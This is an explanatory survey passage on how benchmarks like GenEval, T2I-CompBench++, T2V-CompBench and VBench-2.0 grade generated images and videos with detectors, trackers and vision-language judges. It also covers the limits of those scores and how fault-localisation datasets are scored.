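GenEval has little room left to measure improvement. With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini. The automatic scores for the same images ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%, which makes that room look larger than it is.

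### Questions instead of boxes

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts combine 40 objects, only half of them from COCO, with colors, materials, patterns, relations and counts from two to seven. A typical prompt is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Each prompt contains three to ten single facts, which the paper calls atoms, and an image is correct only if it gets every atom right.

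People judged half of the benchmark. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best result, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Gemini drew the requested objects 99.0% of the time, but got counts and positions right only about 70% of the time.

The new grader, Soft-TIFA, doesn't use a detector. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one question per atom and records the probability that the model gives to the expected answer. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, there are two ways to combine them:

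Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right, and the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt. In the bicycles and cows example, Flux.1-dev drew the right objects, color, material and arrangement, and each got a probability of about 0.99. But both counts were wrong and got probabilities near zero. The arithmetic mean is 0.71 and the geometric mean is 0.01.

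The paper compares graders by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean reached 94.5%. VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4%, and TIFA, which has a language model write the questions and counts the correct answers, reached 91.6%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. The geometric mean gave Gemini 44.6%, but people accepted only 31.0% of its images. The new grader therefore overestimates Gemini's whole-prompt accuracy by 13.6 points, whereas the old one underestimated it by 17.7. This is probably because a single failure has less effect on the mean in a longer prompt. If nine atoms have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.01, the geometric mean is still 0.63,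 even though the image is wrong. The arithmetic mean is much closer to people's judgments of single atoms, with 82.8% for Gemini compared with 84.4% from people.

Soft-TIFA also scores verbs such as "chasing" too low. It gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31.4% on them, while people gave 65.0%. Like any fixed grader, it can also become less accurate as new generators are released. In tests with three successive Qwen models as the judge, VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after the judge. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, possibly because short questions about one fact are easier to answer about unfamiliar images.

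Without the detector, people have no boxes to check when something goes wrong. If GenEval counts three handbags instead of four, its boxes show which one it missed. Soft-TIFA shows which question failed, but not where in the image the model went wrong.

### GenEval scores in 2026

Researchers still report GenEval scores. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.87 for its generator, the same as Qwen-Image's. In July 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues used GenEval as one of their two main benchmarks in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*.

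*RAISE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.94 without training a new generator. The system generates several candidates with Flux.1-dev, and a vision-language model checks the best one against a list of requirements, using captions, detected boxes and depth estimates as evidence. The system then rewrites the prompt, tries new random noise or edits the image until the important requirements are met or it reaches a limit.

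The rise to 0.94 is impressive, but much of it probably came from images that a detector can recognize more easily. In the 2025 human study, people already accepted 95.3% of Flux.1-dev's images when the prompts were rewritten, while GenEval passed only 79.6%. By human judgment, the generator had less than five points left to gain. The system also uses detected boxes to decide what to fix, so one would expect its images to become easier to detect.

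*Lens* (2026) does this openly. Its instructions for rewriting GenEval prompts state that the benchmark uses object detection and box positions, and call for a prompt that is easy to render "in a way that GenEval can verify". It is reasonable to ask for clear, separate, well-lit objects, but a higher GenEval score from this kind of rewriting doesn't show that the generator follows ordinary prompts any better. The same concern applies to generators trained directly on GenEval scores.

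### Where detector rules agree with people best and worst

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses different graders for different kinds of prompt. The benchmark has 8,000 prompts in eight categories, including colors, shapes, counts and relations. The UniDet detector grades counts and positions, and vision-language models grade most of the rest.

The rules differ from GenEval's, and this can change the verdict. For "left of", the horizontal distance between the centers must exceed the vertical distance, and the boxes must have an IoU below 0.1. Suppose the cat and dog boxes from the earlier example are 200 and 300 pixels tall and stand on the same line. Moving the cat 50 pixels to the right raises the IoU to 0.18, so the image fails under this rule. GenEval still passes it, because the cat's center is now at 250 and the limit is 350.

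An image can earn partial credit on a counting prompt. If the prompt names n kinds of object, the image earns 1/(2n) for each kind that is present and another 1/(2n) for each kind with the right count. For "one pear and three knives", an image with one pear and four knives scores 0.75. GenEval has no prompts that specify counts for two kinds of object, but its all-or-nothing scoring would give that image 0.

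To test the graders, three people rated each of 300 images per category from 1 to 5. The next table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the automatic scores and these ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 other metrics on the same benchmark's 2,400 images, and the table also shows its best result in each category.

| Category | Detector rules | Best of the 12 other metrics |
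|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 (TIFA) |
| Left, right, above, below, near | 0.51 | 0.53 (VQAScore) |
| In front of, behind, hidden by | 0.43 | 0.43 (DSG) |

None of the 12 metrics uses a detector with rules, so the comparison has to combine results from two papers, and these don't always match. For the same color metric, Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 and Kasaei and colleagues report 0.61. The table still supports the modest conclusion that detector rules were about as good as the best alternative in each of these categories. No single alternative was best in all three.

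Detector rules were clearly worst at judging depth. Part of the problem may be the rule, which accepts "in front of" only if the first object is closer to the camera and the two boxes have an IoU above 0.5. An image of a cat in front of a chair would fail if the cat's box were 100 pixels square and lay entirely inside the chair's 200-pixel-square box, because their IoU would be 0.25.

Counting scores slightly higher than positions on the flat image in the table, but positions score higher by Kendall's τ, another rank correlation (0.48 against 0.43). In GenEval's study, the detector did best on position relative to human agreement and worst on counting. Checking positions on the flat image is probably the safest use of a detector, while counting depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Actions such as holding or chasing have no simple box rule, and both benchmarks either leave them to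 other graders or omit them.

All the images in these two comparisons came from 2022 and 2023 generators or methods built on them. In *Infinity and Beyond*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) ran six more generators on both benchmarks and got similar rankings, with Infinity-8B first and SDXL and PixArt-α last on each. They treat this as confirmation by an independent method, describing GenEval as less reliant on detectors. But both benchmarks use detectors trained on COCO, so they may agree partly because their detectors make the same errors.

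### Newer detectors and mixed graders

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, October 2026) updates the GenEval approach with newer models. Its 4,800 prompts test whether image generators follow negations, as in "a photo of a non-red cup". RF-DETR finds the objects, SAM 2 refines the masks, SigLIP 2 identifies color and material, and a fourth model estimates depth. Every named object must be present, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

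They compared this grader with vision-language models on 600 images, using the majority of three annotators as the reference.

| Grader | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Detector and rules | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question per requirement | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with the negated requirements phrased as negations | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question about the whole prompt | 0.482 |
| One annotator against the other two | 0.656 |

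The detector pipeline agreed with people on 87% of the images. It wrongly passed 46 and wrongly failed 31, while the best judge wrongly passed 32 and wrongly failed 37. The pipeline used a tenth of the judge's memory, and its results don't depend on how a question is phrased. The 87% may be slightly too high, because the researchers set some of the thresholds using 140 of the same 600 images. The annotators' own agreement figure isn't an upper limit for the pipeline, because a majority of three is a steadier reference than the other two annotators alone.

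Nine of the 11 generators did worse with one negated requirement than with one positive requirement. For color, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. For depth, it rose slightly, from 41.7% to 44.0%, largely because of the grading rule. If two objects are at about the same depth, the program counts neither as in front, so "not in front of" passes by default. This accounted for 55.5% of the passing negated depth statements, compared with 9.2% for left, right, above and below.

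This pipeline still covers only COCO classes. An open-vocabulary detector removes that limit in principle because it accepts any phrase as a class name. *SANEval* (2026) is a benchmark built for open vocabularies, and *ELDiff* (2026) uses an open-vocabulary detector to check 31,600 images, although its prompts combine COCO objects. A wider vocabulary doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the detector needs to be tested separately on generated images.

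*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) describes a good way to run a human check. Four annotators checked 120 pairs of prompts for object presence, count, placement and the direction an object faces. The study then validated the detector separately from the final verdict, so that a missed object wouldn't be mistaken for a position error. Direction matters because "to the left of the dog" can mean the viewer's left or the dog's, and bounding boxes don't show which way the dog is facing.

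Other graders rely more on a vision-language model. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) asks Qwen2.5-VL-72B ten multiple-choice questions about each image and takes a vote over five rounds, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. The verifier in *RAISE* combines the two approaches by giving the language model boxes and depths as text, from which it infers what they imply. Such a grader could handle the suitcase under the table, but it would again depend on a model's judgment, and a wrong box could cause a wrong grade.

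### Marking where an image is faulty

GenEval checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, not whether the objects are well formed. The instructions for the 2025 human study include an image of two dogs, one with two faces. They told annotators to accept it as matching "two dogs" but mark its quality as poor. GenEval would pass the image if its detector found two dogs.

The 2024 dataset RichHF-18K was an early resource for training models to find such faults. The model trained on it returns quality scores and heatmaps, in which brighter areas are more likely to be faulty. One heatmap shows visual defects, such as distorted body parts, and another shows where the image doesn't match the prompt. A successor, *ImageDoctor* (2025), raised the average correlation between predicted and human scores from 0.586 to 0.741 and predicted better heatmaps.

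That correlation concerns the quality scores, so it doesn't measure how well the model locates faults. The heatmap has to be compared separately with the areas that people marked. A program can compute the pixel-by-pixel correlation or squared error between the two maps, or threshold the predicted map and calculate IoU. Faultless images need separate treatment, as empty lists did for boxes, because IoU is undefined when both maps are empty. A blank predicted map also has a tiny squared error even when it misses a small defect.

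Faults are also harder to outline than objects. If a hand has six fingers, one annotator may mark the extra finger and another the whole hand. If a finger is missing, there are no pixels to mark. A low IoU may therefore mean only that two people outlined the same fault differently.

*SalArt-VQA* (2026) avoids outlines by asking about location as a multiple-choice question. The model gets an image with four candidate boxes and picks the one that best captures the most noticeable fault, or "none" if the image is a real photograph or no box contains a fault. A program grades the answer letter by exact match. This works even when the edges of a fault are vague, but guessing succeeds one time in five. The model also never has to find the fault without help, as a grader for new images would, because new images don't have candidate boxes yet.

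Results on one set of faults may not carry over to another. *ArtifactLens* (2026) argues that vision-language models need only a few hundred labels to detect faults, and it tests this on five existing datasets of images of malformed people. No earlier work had used more than one of these datasets. Since each new generator is likely to make different mistakes, a fault finder needs regular checks against fresh human labels, as GenEval's detector does.

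## Grading generated video with detection and tracking

A program can grade a generated video by running a detector on each frame and applying the rules it would use for a single image, but some errors appear only when it compares frames. If a prompt asks for four pandas, the detector may find four in every frame even though one panda disappeared as another appeared elsewhere.

Prompts can also describe spatial relations that last or change over time. A cat sitting to the left of a fireplace should stay there, while a dog described as moving from the right of an apple to its left has to start on the right. Motion is harder to judge because objects also move across the picture when the camera does. For example, a parked car drifts left in the picture when the camera pans right.

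### From boxes in each frame to one verdict

A grading program usually works in five steps.

1. Sample frames, for example 16 spread evenly over the video.
2. Run a detector on each frame and keep the boxes above a confidence threshold.
3. Link the boxes that show the same object into a track.
4. Compute whatever the prompt specifies, such as a count, a relative position or a displacement.
5. Combine the results from all frames into one verdict.

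The simplest way to link boxes is to match them one-to-one by IoU between neighboring frames, which only works if the frames are close together in time. Suppose a box 100 pixels wide moves 10 pixels per frame in a five-second video with 24 frames per second. Its IoU from one frame to the next is 0.82. If only 16 frames are sampled, the box moves about 80 pixels between samples and the IoU drops to 0.11, so the program may treat it as a new object. Tracking through every frame and sampling only for grading is therefore safer. A tracker such as SAM 2, which follows a mask from the first frame onward, can replace steps 2 and 3, but any method can confuse two similar objects when they cross.

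The rule in step 5 can matter as much as the detector. Suppose a video correctly shows four pandas, and the program counts them correctly on 95% of frames, with independent errors. The program gets all 16 sampled frames right with probability 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44, so a rule that requires a correct count on every frame rejects more than half of the correct videos. A majority vote passes nearly all of them, but it also passes a video in which one panda vanishes for four of the 16 frames. The table compares these rules with one that fails a video only after three wrong frames in a row.

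| Rule | Correct videos passed (%) | Videos with a panda missing for four frames passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame right | 44 | 0 |
| At least nine of 16 frames right | over 99.9 | 99.8 |
| No three wrong frames in a row | 99.8 | 10 |

The third rule looks best here because a real disappearance lasts for several frames, while the simulated detector errors are scattered. Real detectors often repeat an error over several frames because neighboring frames look alike. A detector that mistakes an unusual dining table for a bench in one frame will probably do so in the next.

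Suppose the detector is wrong on every frame of 4% of the correct videos and on about 1% of frames in the rest. It is still right on 95% of frames overall, but a majority vote now passes only 96% of correct videos, and sampling more frames wouldn't help. The strict rule passes 81%, more than before, because the errors fall in fewer videos. Accuracy on single frames therefore isn't enough to choose a rule, and the whole grader needs to be compared with human verdicts on complete videos.

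If a relation has to change during the video, the program should check the starting relation in the early frames and the final one in the late frames, rather than averaging or voting over the whole video. It should also confirm that the same track connects the two.

### Rules for position, number and direction

VBench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, already applied detectors to generated video. Its "multiple objects" prompts, such as "a bird and a cat", only require both objects to appear, so nothing has to move or change. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *VBench-2.0* that many of the qualities VBench measures are close to saturation.

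*T2V-CompBench* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,400 prompts, each with at least one active verb, divided equally among seven categories. Vision-language models grade four categories, including actions and interactions. Grounding DINO, the detector that accepts free text, supplies boxes on 16 frames for grading two more, positions and counts. A point tracker grades the seventh, direction of motion.

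For "left of", the program compares the centers of the two boxes as in the image benchmark T2I-CompBench++, but overlap only lowers the score. A frame with the correct arrangement scores 1 − IoU, and any other frame scores 0. The cat and dog that failed the image benchmark at an IoU of 0.18 would earn 0.82 here. "In front of" and "behind" use the average depth inside each object's mask. The video's score is the average over its frames, so different problems can produce the same score. A video scores 0.675 if the cat is on the correct side in 12 of 16 frames with an IoU of 0.1, or if it is on the correct side in every frame with an IoU of 0.325.

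Counting is stricter within each frame, where each kind of object earns 1 for the exact number and 0 otherwise. For "Four pandas munch bamboo in the garden", one generator's video had the correct count in 1 of 16 frames, scoring 0.0625, and another's had it in 14 of 16, scoring 0.875. The second score doesn't show whether a panda disappeared in the other two frames or the detector missed one. The rule also doesn't link boxes between frames, so it doesn't check whether they show the same four pandas.

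For motion, the program separates the object from the background, follows points on both, and subtracts one average movement from the other:

Actual movement = average movement of the object's points − average movement of the background's points

Suppose the prompt asks for a dog running left, and the camera follows it. The dog stays in the middle of the picture, so its points don't move, while the background moves 60 pixels to the right. Subtracting the background's movement from the dog's gives −60, which counts as movement to the left. If the dog stands still while the camera pans right, both move 60 pixels to the left and the difference is 0. A single average for the background works less well if the camera moves sideways through the scene, because nearby trees shift further than distant hills.

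In each category, three people rated how well each of 90 videos matched its prompt. The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between these ratings and the automatic scores.

| Category | Detector or tracker | Best vision-language model | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Count | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Direction of motion | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

With 90 videos, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so the lead in counting could be due to chance. The lead in motion is much clearer. An earlier detector method, which only compared the object's location in the first and last frames, reached 0.23. The gap between the two methods supports subtracting the camera's movement, although the new method also follows points through the whole video. The vision-language models in the comparison were versions of LLaVA, which are now old,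 so current models might do better.

The boxes also show why a generator failed. When asked to place one object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another, Kling 1.0 drew both objects in 90% of its videos but placed them correctly in only 57% of those. LVD, which uses a language model to plan the layout first, drew both in 63% of its videos and placed them correctly in 90% of those. LVD was also the best of the 22 generators tested on motion, but its object moved clearly in the requested direction in only 47% of the videos where it appeared.

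These rules suit videos of two to five seconds. Sun and colleagues point out that 16 frames may be too few for a longer video, and that objects have more time to cover distance, which can raise the motion score.

### What people found when they counted

*Can You Count to Nine?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided detector errors by having five students check videos from ten generators. The prompts asked for one, three, five, seven or nine objects, with 33 prompts for each number. The table shows the percentage of videos with the correct number of objects.

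| Objects requested | Worst generator | Mean of ten | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 91 | 97 |
| 3 | 21 | 46 | 61 |
| 5 | 3 | 27 | 58 |
| 7 | 0 | 17 | 30 |
| 9 | 0 | 7 | 18 |

The best generator overall, Pika 2.2, got half of its videos right. Mochi 1 had the lowest counting accuracy, at 25%, even though 93% of its objects were recognizable.

Even these figures may be too high. When the students disagreed about a video, it passed if just one of them reported the requested number. If each of five raters had a 5% chance of reporting that number by mistake, independently of the others, a wrong video would pass 23% of the time. Requiring success on all 16 frames has the opposite problem, because a single error can fail a correct video.

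The low scores also suggest that it would be hard to pick out good videos with a detector. Suppose 7% of videos with nine requested objects are right, and a grader passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Almost 60% of the videos it passes would be wrong. All ten generators date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table probably understates what current generators can do.

### Comparing an object's path with the requested one

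Some generators let the user specify where an object should be in each frame, which gives the grader a reference region. *MagicMotion* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduced MagicBench, a benchmark that takes object paths from 600 real videos. It has 100 videos for each number of controlled objects from one to five, and another 100 with more than five.

1. The generator receives the first frame and the requested path of each object.
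2. SAM 2 receives the correct masks for the first frame and follows the objects through the generated video.
3. A program computes the IoU between each tracked mask and the requested mask in every frame, and averages the results. It does the same with boxes.

The next table shows some of the results, in percent. DAVIS is an older, smaller set of videos.

| Generator | Form of the requested path | MagicBench, masks | MagicBench, boxes | DAVIS, masks | DAVIS, boxes |
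|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeViTor | Points | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 31.4 |
| Tora | Points | 59.0 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 50.9 |
| SG-I2V | Boxes | 68.8 | 74.4 | 37.4 | 51.0 |
| MagicMotion | Boxes | 76.6 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 72.8 |
| MagicMotion | Masks | 91.6 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 85.0 |

The 91.6% in the last row isn't comparable with most of the other scores because that version received the object's exact outline in every frame, while LeViTor and Tora received only the center. When both models receive boxes, MagicMotion's lead over SG-I2V on MagicBench masks is about 8 points instead of 23.

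The score only covers objects that SAM 2 follows from the first frame. In one test of a version with different training data, the user wanted to move a boy to the center of the picture, and the generator added another child beside him. If the boy followed his path, the extra child wouldn't lower his IoU. Running a detector on the later frames and counting people would catch this. Li and colleagues also used a version of SAM 2 to make the reference masks, so if it lost part of an object in both the real and the generated video, the two masks could still agree.

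### Where questions replaced boxes

Detectors work best when whole objects are visible. Zheng and colleagues found that when prompts described two people interacting, such as one person helping another comb their hair, generators often showed only part of a person, perhaps just a hand. The detector couldn't handle this when they tried to count people, so they switched to descriptions and questions, because a caption could mention the second person.

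Their grader for interactions uses a vision-language model, LLaVA-Video-7B, to describe the video twice, once in detail and once following a template in which one person does something to another. A language model then checks that the detailed description contains more than one person and that the action matches the prompt. Both checks are necessary because the template led LLaVA-Video to describe two people even when the video showed only one.

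The grader also uses questions to check changes of position. For the dog that moves from the right of an apple to the left, one question covers the relation at the start and another covers the relation at the end, and both answers must be yes. The grader doesn't check whether the dog moved, so a video with two dogs, one on each side of the apple, could pass. Zheng and colleagues leave this problem to future work because they considered the movement too hard to judge. A tracker would catch this case if it could follow a dog reliably. The loophole doesn't seem to have helped the generators much, since all four scored between 19% and 21%.

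VBench-2.0 still uses bounding boxes to test whether objects merge, split or disappear. The detector YOLO-World counts the objects in each frame, and the generators scored between 71% and 76%. For camera movements, a tracker follows points near the edges of the picture. If the camera pans left, these points should all move right. This test measures the background's movement, whereas T2V-CompBench subtracts it.

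The paper reports close agreement with people in every category. But it calculates this agreement from how often each of the four generators won comparisons, so each category has only four data points. Two unrelated rankings of four generators would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24. This calculation also doesn't show how often the verdict on a single video is right.

Newer models answer video questions better than LLaVA-Video-7B, but they still make mistakes. In *VGenST-Bench*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 1,200 generated videos that people had checked for quality. A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it answered correctly with the options in every rotated order. Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 85.6%, compared with 99.0% for people. On the videos about changing quantities, no model scored above 71.6%, while people scored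 100%. Not every question about those videos asks for a count, but the result is a reason to keep using boxes to count objects that are fully visible.

### Mazes and falling balls

A program can compute the correct result for a maze in advance. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds each maze with standard algorithms, places the start and goal in opposite corners, and uses a search to find the shortest path. Because the program has the position of every wall, it can check whether the path in a generated video is connected and stays inside the corridors.

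*Wan-R1* (2026) includes an example of why a rule may be safer than a model judge here. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a perfect score of 1.0 to a maze video with visible glitches and wrote that it contained none, apparently because the video had a recognizable maze and something moving toward the goal. *Wan-R1* also compares the tracked path with the correct one, which catches a wrong route, but a glitch elsewhere in the picture would need a separate check.

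Requiring an exact match with one stored path is too strict. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) points out that many mazes have several valid solutions and that a small tracking error can fail a correct video. Its grader uses SAM 2 to extract the moving object's path, then passes the video if the object reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. It also rejects videos in which the goal itself moves (goal drift), which could otherwise pass.

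The rules for a toy car in *VGI-Bench* (2026) are more detailed:

- The maze, including the start and goal, stays the same throughout.
- The car never crosses a wall. Touching or briefly overlapping one is allowed, as long as the car doesn't reach the other side.
- The car moves continuously, without jumps or duplicates.
- It turns at junctions and follows a possible route.
- It comes to a full stop on the goal.

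The allowance for touching a wall makes the rule less sensitive to tracking errors. Suppose each cell of the maze is 40 pixels wide and the car's center is 5 pixels from a wall. A 10-pixel tracking error toward the wall would put the center in the next cell, and a program that only compared cells would report a crossing. The rule avoids this mistake by checking whether the car continues on the other side.

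Averaging over frames doesn't work well for grading wall crossings. A car can pass through a wall in a frame or two and then follow a corridor normally. If one frame in 16 shows the crossing, the video still obeys the rules in 94% of its frames, but it hasn't solved the maze. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) asks a judge for percentages of this kind, covering how often the maze stays unchanged, the path obeys the rules and the video makes progress. In its task the model draws a red line, so a crossing remains visible in later frames. An early crossing therefore lowers the score more than a late one, though both make the solution wrong.

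A grader can also check a video against simple physics. If air resistance is negligible, a ball dropped from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 over four equal time intervals. A grader could track the ball and check these ratios without knowing its size or its distance from the camera, provided the camera stays still and films from the side. For example, the ball might fall 5, 15, 25 and 35 pixels, for a total of 80. A ball that falls 20 pixels in each interval also ends up 80 pixels lower, so comparing only the first and last frames would miss the error.

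Many physical events have no such formula. VBench-2.0 includes liquids in space, melting and combustion, and grades them with questions about what should be visible. Before scoring a video, the grader checks whether the starting situation matches the prompt, and excludes the video if it doesn't. This prevents a glass of bubbling water on Earth from passing as a liquid in space. But a generator that often fails to set up the hard cases is then graded mostly on easier ones, so the share of excluded videos should appear beside the score.

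### Marking where and when a video goes wrong

Many faults in generated video don't violate any particular part of the prompt. *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeeptraceReward, a dataset of faults that people noticed. Annotators went through 3,318 videos from seven generators frame by frame and marked 4,334 faults, each with a box and its start and end times. They explained 62.7% of the faults in words. Typical examples are a kettle that seems to melt, a third arm that appears during a gesture, and two otters that blend into one. The dataset also includes 3,318 real videos.

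A model has to say whether a video is real or fake. If it answers "fake", it must also give a box, a starting time and an explanation. GPT-4.1 grades the explanation against the annotator's, and rules grade the box and the time:

Time distance = |predicted start − annotated start| / length of the video

Overall = (accuracy + explanation + box IoU + 100 − time distance) / 4

All values run from 0 to 100, and a lower distance is better. The center distance in the table compares the middles of the two boxes and isn't part of the overall score.

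| Model | Real or fake | Explanation | Box IoU | Center distance | Time distance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.7 | 40.9 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 100.0 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 31.3 | 21.8 | 23.7 | 100.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 44.7 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 74.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 38.4 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, trained | 99.4 | 70.6 | 32.6 | 13.6 | 21.9 | 70.2 |

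Fu and colleagues conclude that timing is the hardest part, but the proprietary models' time distances of 100 are suspicious. The average video lasts 5.7 seconds and the average fault 4.0 seconds, so faults start on average no more than about 1.7 seconds in. A model that always answered "0 seconds" would have a time distance of about 30 or less. The proprietary models probably gave no time, or one the program couldn't read. Always answering "0 seconds" would raise their overall scores by about 17 points, which is half of GPT-5's gap to the best trained model. The distances of 100 also explain how the trained Qwen model beat GPT-5 overall while doing worse on everything except time.

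The box scores have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 marked the entire frame in about 64% of cases, yet its box IoU was twice GPT-5's. If a fault fills a fifth of the picture, a box around the whole frame has an IoU of 0.2. The center distance can't exceed 50, because the center of that box is always the middle of the frame. GPT-4.1's lead is therefore weak evidence that it was better than GPT-5 at finding faults.

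The trained VideoLLaMA3 model learned something about location, since its IoU rose from 0 to 32.6. Its 99.4% accuracy at recognizing fakes may partly reflect differences between the video sources, because the test videos come from the same generators as the training videos and all the real ones come from a single dataset. The result doesn't show that the model would find faults in videos from a new generator.

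*Skyra* (2025) pairs fake videos with real ones to address one source of false alarms. Its training explanations come from a model prompted to describe, in chronological order, every fault that human annotators marked in the fake video. For the real video, the model must inspect the corresponding regions and explain why they look normal. This could discourage a detector from treating every hand or reflection as suspicious. But the model writing the explanations is given the answer, so it may justify a verdict with details it wouldn't have noticed by itself.

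A better output format would connect place and time. *VideoVeritas* (2026), which trains models to recognize generated video, includes a separate exercise in finding described content. The model returns a time span and one box for every whole second within it. A program can grade such an output with one number:

Score = sum of the box IoUs over the seconds that both spans share / number of seconds in either span

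Suppose a fault lasts from second 9 through second 13, and the model marks seconds 11 through 15. The spans share three seconds and cover seven in total. If the boxes have an IoU of 0.8 in the shared seconds, the score is 2.4 / 7 = 0.34. A correct box at the wrong time scores zero, whereas DeeptraceReward would give it full credit for location.

The format also needs careful checking. A strict parser would reject the example in the *VideoVeritas* prompt, which gives a span from 8.125 to 13.483 seconds but lists boxes for only three of the five whole seconds in it.
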